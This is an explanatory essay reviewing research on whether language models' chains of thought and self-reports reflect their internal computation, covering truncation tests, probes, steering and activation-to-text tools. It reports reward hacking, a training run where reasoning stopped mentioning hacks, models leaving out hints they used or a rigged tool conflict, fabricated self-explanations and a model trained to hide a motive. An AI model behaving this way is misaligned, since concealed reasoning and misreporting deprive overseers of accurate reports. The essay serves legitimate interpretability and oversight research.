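Researchers can alter a chain of thought to look for steps that don't affect the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two such tests on a 175-billion-parameter model whose chains averaged about four sentences. In the first, the researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If it gave the same answer with most of the chain missing, the answer didn't depend on the missing sentences. In the second, they planted an error in one sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed.

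In one problem, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its chain of thought, the model calculated 6%. This wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

The changed answer shows that the model used the altered sentence. But the test could easily have missed this, because 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. A model that picked the nearest option would have kept its original answer despite relying on the false figure.

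The table shows results for four of the eight tasks. The first two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed when the team cut or altered a chain, averaged over all the places where they did so.

| Task | Chain cut short | Error planted | Accuracy without and with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
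| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

On easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer, however its chain of thought was altered. The logic problems show that a model can depend on its written reasoning while gaining little from it. Tampering with the chain often changed the answer, but writing one improved accuracy by only about one point.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced chains with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't using the extra length for hidden calculation. Rewording the chains made little difference, which counts against the idea that their phrasing carried hidden information. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their chains, probably because they could solve more of the problem without writing. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that planted errors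 changed the answer much more often when a model had split the question into subquestions than when it had written an ordinary chain.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because a model that keeps writing after a planted error may correct it and still reach its original answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by cutting off everything after the corrupted step. Even if a model doesn't need its text to reach the answer, the text may still be accurate. For example, someone who sees at once that the answer is 7.2% can write out the same multiplication afterwards for a reader.

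### Text that continues after the answer is settled

Reasoning models write much longer chains than the model Lanham's team tested, so they have more room for text that doesn't contribute to the answer. Boppana and colleagues estimated the model's final answer at each point in chains from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, both by forcing the model to answer early and by using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. They also used another language model to identify which answer, if any, the text had reached by that point.

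On exam questions that mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers often gave the final answer from the start, well before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved more gradually. The team measured the gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.42 on the recall questions and only 0.01 on the harder science questions. GPT-OSS-120B's gap shrank much less, from 0.44 to 0.23.

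DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

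The label may be unfair in some cases. A student who is 90% sure of an answer may still look at the other options, and a genuine check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. In another of the team's examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what a line of code would print in version 3 of the programming language Python. The probe's confidence in an answer based on version 2 rose to about 90%, and stopping the model there would have produced the wrong answer. The model then noticed the difference between the versions and corrected itself.

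Across many questions, though, much of the text wasn't needed to get the answer right. When the team stopped DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

Expressions of doubt are only a modest clue to real uncertainty. According to the paper's summary, backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence shifts a lot. But in DeepSeek-R1's answers to the recall questions, they made up 2.0% of steps even when the probe's reading stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% otherwise. They also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the reading. They tended to come after a change in some comparisons and before one in others, and the pattern depended on how many steps the researchers looked at.

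### Whether readers can spot the steps that matter

Du and colleagues used their resampling method to test whether a step's text indicates how much the step affects the model's answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the model's chance of giving its original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics solutions met this threshold with thinking off, and fewer did with thinking on.

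The team then trained other language models to find these steps from the text alone. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better models ranked highest were consequential, close to the maximum that measurement noise allowed. In solutions that ended correctly, the figure was only 8% to 16%. Wrong solutions often suddenly state a final answer that nothing has led up to, which makes the consequential step easier to spot. In correct solutions, that step looks much like the others. Human mathematicians might do better than these models, but the experiment didn't include any.

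A step with no measured effect can still be necessary. Suppose a model reliably multiplies 24 by 36 as long as it writes out the working. Resampling lets the model keep writing, so it reaches 864 from any point, and no single line changes its chance of getting there. But if a researcher cuts the chain before "24 × 6 = 144" and asks for the answer immediately, the model may fail. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a logical expression, where the model needs the value of each part but would work it out anyway.

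This weakens one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With thinking on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. But their method let the model work through the rest of the chain, so the result shows only that it usually reached the correct answer by the end.

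### When training penalises what a model writes

Training can also make a chain less informative by changing what the model writes about its own behaviour. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they often discover it because the model discusses it in its reasoning.

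Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

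The number of shortcuts the model mentioned may have fallen by much less than the 61% fall in vocabulary suggests. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 of them unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, it would have taken 126 by the end and left about 46 unmentioned. The number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have quadrupled. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that the model's behavior had improved a lot, even though it had become worse.

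People also adjust their reports to suit an experimenter, and psychologists try to prevent this by hiding a study's purpose or keeping answers anonymous. A participant has to guess what the experimenter wants, but training can change a model's reports without any guessing. If chains of thought that mention shortcuts less earn higher scores, training makes such chains more likely, whether or not anything in the model represents a wish to please. The nearest equivalent to an anonymous questionnaire is to leave the reasoning out of the scoring.

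Scoring outcomes in training doesn't guarantee that a model's chain of thought will disclose what influenced its answer. Young reports that when Chen's team used this kind of reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant test didn't yet exist. A model with more control could, in principle, leave out more without its answers getting worse.

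### Asking a model about itself

Instead of reading a chain of thought, a researcher can ask a model how it generally behaves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared such answers with measured behaviour in nine sets of tests. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back, then asked the model to predict those rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject.

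The table gives average correlations between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 none.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the test questions | 0.28 |
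| Other models, asked about themselves and shown the test questions | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

These reports fail Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge, which was whether a self-report is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Showing the models the questions helped, but their answers about themselves still predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. The models seem to have learned how AI assistants tend to behave, and to base their answers about themselves on that.

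Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general changed the answers in one respect, lowering models' estimates by about 15 percentage points on tests where a high rate is harmful. These estimates were also below the models' own measured rates, so the difference wasn't justified. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement.

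Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter choice of comparison model. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a near-twin, such as a model trained in the same way from a different random start, but the researchers did not find this. A less similar comparison model would have made the test too easy, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles a very different one.

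Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and medium-sized models rate themselves from 0 to 9 on questions such as how happy they were, and used probes to track related patterns in their activations. Where ratings and probe readings had a clear positive link, the reading before the question explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. A question about the length of the model's last response shifted the readings just as much. Whatever the patterns represent, the ratings reflected the model's state after the question had changed it more than its state before.

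Other experiments have found signs that models can report accurately on themselves. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and the models predicted those responses better than other models trained on the same facts. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then described their code as insecure. Song and colleagues reply that the other models in Binder's experiment may have been too different from the models they were predicting, and that Betley's models may have drawn on links they learned in earlier training between insecure code and descriptions of it.

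Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoided the second problem by using random preferences. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For Gregor Samsa, for example, it chose between washing machines that differed in price, noise and other features. The researchers randomly set how much each feature mattered to each character, so the model couldn't work out the answer from common sense. They never told the model these importance weights or trained it to state them.

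In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much each feature mattered. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The preferences belonged to fictional characters, so this is a narrow kind of self-knowledge, but the model did learn to report something it had learned only by making choices. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions also learned to choose well, but the weights they reported tended to correlate negatively with the ones they used.

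## Checking written reasoning against a model's internal states

A researcher who runs a language model with public weights can save every activation the network computes while it writes, then run the same text again with some of those activations changed. For closed models, usually only the developer can do this. Psychologists have never had a full record of the thinking they ask people about. They can compare a protocol with a person's moves, timing or eye movements, and in the choice-blindness experiments they knew which face each person had pointed to, but not how the person had arrived at that choice.

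The record of a model's activations is complete, but people can't read it directly because each activation is a list of thousands of numbers. In a model with 64 layers, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens produces 640,000 such lists.

### Probes and interventions

A probe searches these lists for one kind of information. The researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The most common kind gives each number in the activation a weight and adds up the results:

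$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b.$$

Here $h_1, \dots, h_d$ are the numbers in the activation, and training sets the weights and $b$ so that texts with the property score high. The researcher then tries the probe on new texts.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a problem's jobs can run at the same time, like drying shirts, or must run one at a time, like ironing them. The probe could separate the two kinds of problem perfectly by detecting the words "dry" and "iron". To rule this out, the researcher would need problems in which wording and structure vary independently, as Chi's group did with physics. For example, a problem could involve a tumble dryer that holds only one shirt, so that the shirts must be dried one at a time.

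Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present in the activation, and the network may never use it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) describes a probe that Sanyal and colleagues built in 2025 to detect whether a model took a mathematics problem to be solvable. The probe worked, but pushing the activations along the direction it had found didn't change the model's final answers. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent either, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

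To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. One common method, called steering, adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activation with some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A large enough change to a model's internal state, in any direction, will damage its answers, so a good experiment includes a random change of the same size for comparison. The result is also much more convincing if the answer changes to the one the new state implies, rather than to just any wrong answer.

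Interventions can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, so they show that a state can affect the answer, but not how much it normally does. If an intervention doesn't change the answer, the network may have reached it another way.

### Texas and California

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. Or it might produce "Austin" directly because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often appeared together in its training data. The one-word answer doesn't show which of these happened.

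In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for the step it leaves unwritten when it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The team traced which features contributed to "Austin" and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin.

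That path belonged to the replacement, which imitates the original imperfectly. The team therefore tested it by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the features for Dallas | The Texas features weaken, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for "capital" | The features that favour naming a capital weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
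| Suppress the features that favour naming a capital | Claude completes the sentence with something that isn't a capital |
| Replace the features for Texas with those for California | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The last result is strong evidence that Claude used an intermediate state representing Texas, since a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California.

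But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path. Claude was recalling the answer as well as working it out. One solver of the drying puzzle understood that shirts dry together and another remembered the riddle, but the Texas case suggests that a single model can do both at once.

The published cases don't show how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes.

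### Adding one way and describing another

The same team examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to, say, 88 to 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

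This differs from people's practised steps, for which "I just knew it" can be a complete report. Claude instead described a procedure. It did combine the 6 with the 9, but it seems to have made up the carrying. Its answer is closer to what people say when an experimenter asks at the end of a session how they did the tasks. Claude was trained on many of people's explanations of addition, and presumably on none that describe its own method. Some people would probably make the same mistake. Someone who had quickly taken 1 from 36 + 60 might still recite the school method if a child asked how they got the answer.

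Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the case is weaker evidence about chains of thought, which come before the answer. If a model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", later steps can use those figures. The school method may then be a fair description of how the model got the total, though the written steps still wouldn't show how it computed 6 + 9.

A model's answers can also contradict information in its activations. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the researchers added a concept such as "death" or "programming" to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the opening of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. As in the choice-blindness experiments, they knew the true answer. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without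 one.

The researchers also translated the activations at each layer into the word they made most likely. After an injection, the later layers showed a clear shift towards "yes", which faded in the last two or three layers. The answer also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt explained how a model could detect an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without one.

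General confusion may explain part of this, because injections also shifted answers to misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. But it can't explain everything. With the best prompt and a list of nine concepts, activations near the end of the network identified the injected concept 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for cats or bread. So a model's "no" is poor evidence that the information is missing.

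### Abstract structure in a disguised puzzle

A model can recall a fact such as Texas without grasping a problem's deep structure. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied a puzzle that can be solved only from its structure. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, and the four actions are pick up, put down, stack and unstack. A disguised version keeps the rules but changes the words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block that sits on another is said to "crave" it.

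The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles, but only 35% of the same puzzles when they were disguised with the original set of substitute words. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 18%. Across 15 sets of substitute words, QwQ's score ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new words suggested another sensible activity, such as planting and harvesting. The words' ordinary meanings evidently interfered with its problem solving, as wording also does in tests that alter problems without examining the model's internal states.

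The team then followed the activations at the action words as the chain of thought grew. For each disguise, they averaged the activations for each action and subtracted the average over all four:

$$\tilde r_a = r_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} r_{a'}.$$

The remainder distinguishes "attack" from the other three actions. QwQ's representations of the same action grew more alike across disguises over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, then levelled off. They also came to resemble those from undisguised puzzles. If QwQ represented only the words, "attack" should have little in common with another disguise's word for picking up.

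This convergence alone doesn't explain why QwQ can solve the puzzles, because the model it was built from, before reasoning training, showed nearly the same convergence when it read QwQ's chains of thought. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models in general adapt to new word meanings this way, and that reasoning models differ by writing the long text that makes this possible. If so, the chain of thought helps build the abstract representation, though it may not describe that representation.

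To test whether the representations matter, the team took them from late in 40 successful attempts and mixed them into the early part of attempts at 100 other puzzles. At each action word between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activation with

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v,$$

rescaled to its original size. The added part $v$ came from the same disguise, from the average over all the disguises, or from random numbers.

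In the first ten layers, even random numbers improved accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the misleading meanings of the words. From about layer 20 on, the real representations helped much more than random ones, and the average over all disguises helped most. The experiment's best-known figure, a rise from 33% to 43%, is close to the best case. The average gain across disguises was at most about three percentage points.

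Two further experiments supported this conclusion. Replacing each action word's activations with the averaged representation for that action gave better results than using the representation for a different action. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower when the representations were subtracted than in a shuffled control. But some other shuffled controls produced gains around layer 30 that Kharlapenko and colleagues couldn't explain.

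The averaged representations are the most interesting because no single set of words can account for them. They may have worked best partly because averaging over more examples removes noise. The average also included the disguised version being tested, so this wasn't a pure test of transfer to new words. Still, the three interventions together are decent evidence that a reasoning model can build a representation of what an action does and use it to solve a problem. They covered only one model, QwQ, and one puzzle, and QwQ still failed most of the disguised versions.

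### Probes for steps and for solvability

In a broader study, *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations distinguish the kinds of step in a chain of thought. They divided correct solutions from three models into steps of eight kinds, based on George Pólya's account of mathematical problem-solving. These kinds included extracting information from the problem, breaking it into parts, recalling a formula, deducing something and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the steps and, on a sample of 84, matched the majority of human coders 76.2% of the time.

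The team trained probes on some of the steps and tested them on others. They also trained classifiers that used only the words in a step, or only its position in the chain. The table gives the chance that each probe or classifier scores a random step of a given kind above a random step of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier sees | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
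|---|---|---|
| Position in the chain | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words in the step | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

The probe for Qwen3-8B still scored 0.919 on steps containing words typical of a different kind of step. In the middle layers, the same token had different activations depending on the kind of step it appeared in. When the researchers blocked the network's access to the 30 tokens before a step, the activation at the start of the step matched its label less well, so the preceding text had helped form that activation.

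Jeong and colleagues conclude that models maintain a faithful correspondence between what they write and how they represent it internally, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the probes only had to find what a good reader could already get from it. The probes beat a classifier that only counts words, which shows that the activations summarise the text well, as expected of a network that has to continue that text. The masking experiment shows what shaped the activations, but not whether the model's answer depended on them.

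The labels also describe a step's role in the solution, not whether it suits the problem, so recalling the wrong formula still counts as recalling a formula. In solutions with wrong answers, the probes scored 0.955 on steps containing a factual error and 0.971 on comparable steps without one. They would also score almost as high for the solver who recited a principle of evaporation that had played no part in the answer as for one who had used it.

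Xiros and colleagues chose a property closer to understanding: whether a problem can be solved. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. Models often invent solutions to problems of the altered kind. The team trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's text treated it as solvable.

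On the same scale as before, the probe for real solvability scored between 0.655 and 0.872 across seven models, and the probe for what the text conveyed scored between 0.831 and 0.937. The two probes used related but different directions in the activations, with cosine similarities between 0.255 and 0.647 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When a model invented a solution instead of objecting to the problem, the second probe's reading changed more than the first's.

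Prompts had a similar effect. After a strong hint that the problem might be unsolvable, only the probe for the text changed its verdict in 55.2% of Gemma 4's responses to unsolvable problems. Only the probe for real solvability changed in 8.4%, and both changed in 6.7%. Xiros and colleagues take this to mean that the hint mostly changes what a model conveys rather than its internal representation of whether the problem is solvable.

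This result may be partly due to how the team trained the probes. They pooled responses to all the prompts, and whether a problem is solvable doesn't depend on the prompt. Training therefore rewarded the first probe for ignoring the hints and the second for following their effects. The first probe may also detect traces that the alterations left in the problems, which wouldn't show that the model knows they are unsolvable. Interventions are better evidence, and the team reports that steering along these directions made models more willing to decline unsolvable problems. The matter isn't settled, though, because a similar intervention in Sanyal's earlier experiment had no effect on the answers.

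### Putting activations into words

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English without needing a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

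1. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Its attempt is $\hat h$.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ as small as possible.

A description scores well if it lets the reconstructor recover the activation. The usual measure is the share of variance explained,

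$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require readable English, so the developers first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

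The researchers tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked to complete the couplet. At the end of that line, before Claude had written anything, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the two results. About half the time, Claude's line then ended in "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd.

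Adding a direction associated with mice might only make the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment is more informative. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, much as models in hint tests leave out the hint, but the descriptions of its internal states did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction. The edit named no number for the model to repeat. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

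Another method sometimes confirmed what the descriptions suggested. In one case, Claude answered an arithmetic question using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a trace of its features, like the one in the Texas case, supported this.

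Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several faults in the tool. Its descriptions often include false claims about the text the model has just read, such as quotes that don't appear in it. Readers can catch those errors by checking the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It also reads only one layer, and it writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it over a long chain of thought takes too much compute.

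The developers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means. Used this way, the tool can find things that a model conceals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model trained to hide a motive. Automated investigators with the tool uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, and those without it in under 3%.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

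In October 2026 the philosopher Kristina Šekrst and her co-author Barbara Geld objected that the training score measures whether a description identifies an activation rather than whether it explains what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description that names some words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

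In their comparison with the Texas case, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first hints at why Texas came up. A score based on identifying the right state wouldn't rate the first any higher. Lindsey's team tested the role of the Texas features by changing them and observing the effect on the answer. A good reconstruction doesn't test that role.

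*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and the other starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. But when a language model checked their claims against the text, the average scores were only 7.6% for the first and 0.7% for the second.

Claude's false descriptions apparently scored well because a few true words can account for most of the score. The descriptions almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and a version trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers those words, still explained 67% of the variance. The model was also small, and its autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, whose claims were right 64% of the time about themes and 24% of the time about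 details. The experiment checked only claims about the text, and no comparable figure exists for claims about what a model was thinking.

The developers' interventions partly answer the objection, because changing "reward" to "penalty" altered Claude's choices. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence came from the steering, and that the score contributed nothing to it. They also suggest that steering with the difference might work like adding an instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. If so, the result would show that Claude responds to such information, but not that the original activation was a belief about rewards. Both replies seem right to me, but the tool is still useful as a source of guesses, which is how its developers recommend using it.

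Šekrst and Geld's more worrying claim is that independent checks are missing where people most want the tool, for example to find out whether a model is hiding an aim. Nobody has a true record of such an aim to compare with the description. But they themselves propose a way to test the description: edit the part about what a state does, steer the model with the resulting difference, and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. This could show that a description is false, though it wouldn't prove that the model has a hidden aim.

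The verbalizer works from a stored activation after the event, so it also isn't thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. It is more like an observer interpreting someone else's brain scan than a person saying what is on their mind.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use words in a more limited way. Their system, VERITAS, estimates which words each activation makes the model more likely to produce, and tracks how these change across layers and through the chain of thought. It then compares the pattern with those from chains that existing datasets label faithful or unfaithful. In the faithful chains, the activations stayed closer to words about the problem's context, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. In the unfaithful chains, words about explaining and reporting became dominant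 early.

VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing would score 0.5. The best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. The improvement depends on the datasets' labels being right, and VERITAS still makes many errors. If 100 of 1,000 chains were unfaithful and VERITAS judged each kind correctly 75% of the time, it would catch 75 of the unfaithful chains and wrongly flag 225 faithful ones, so three out of four warnings would be false.
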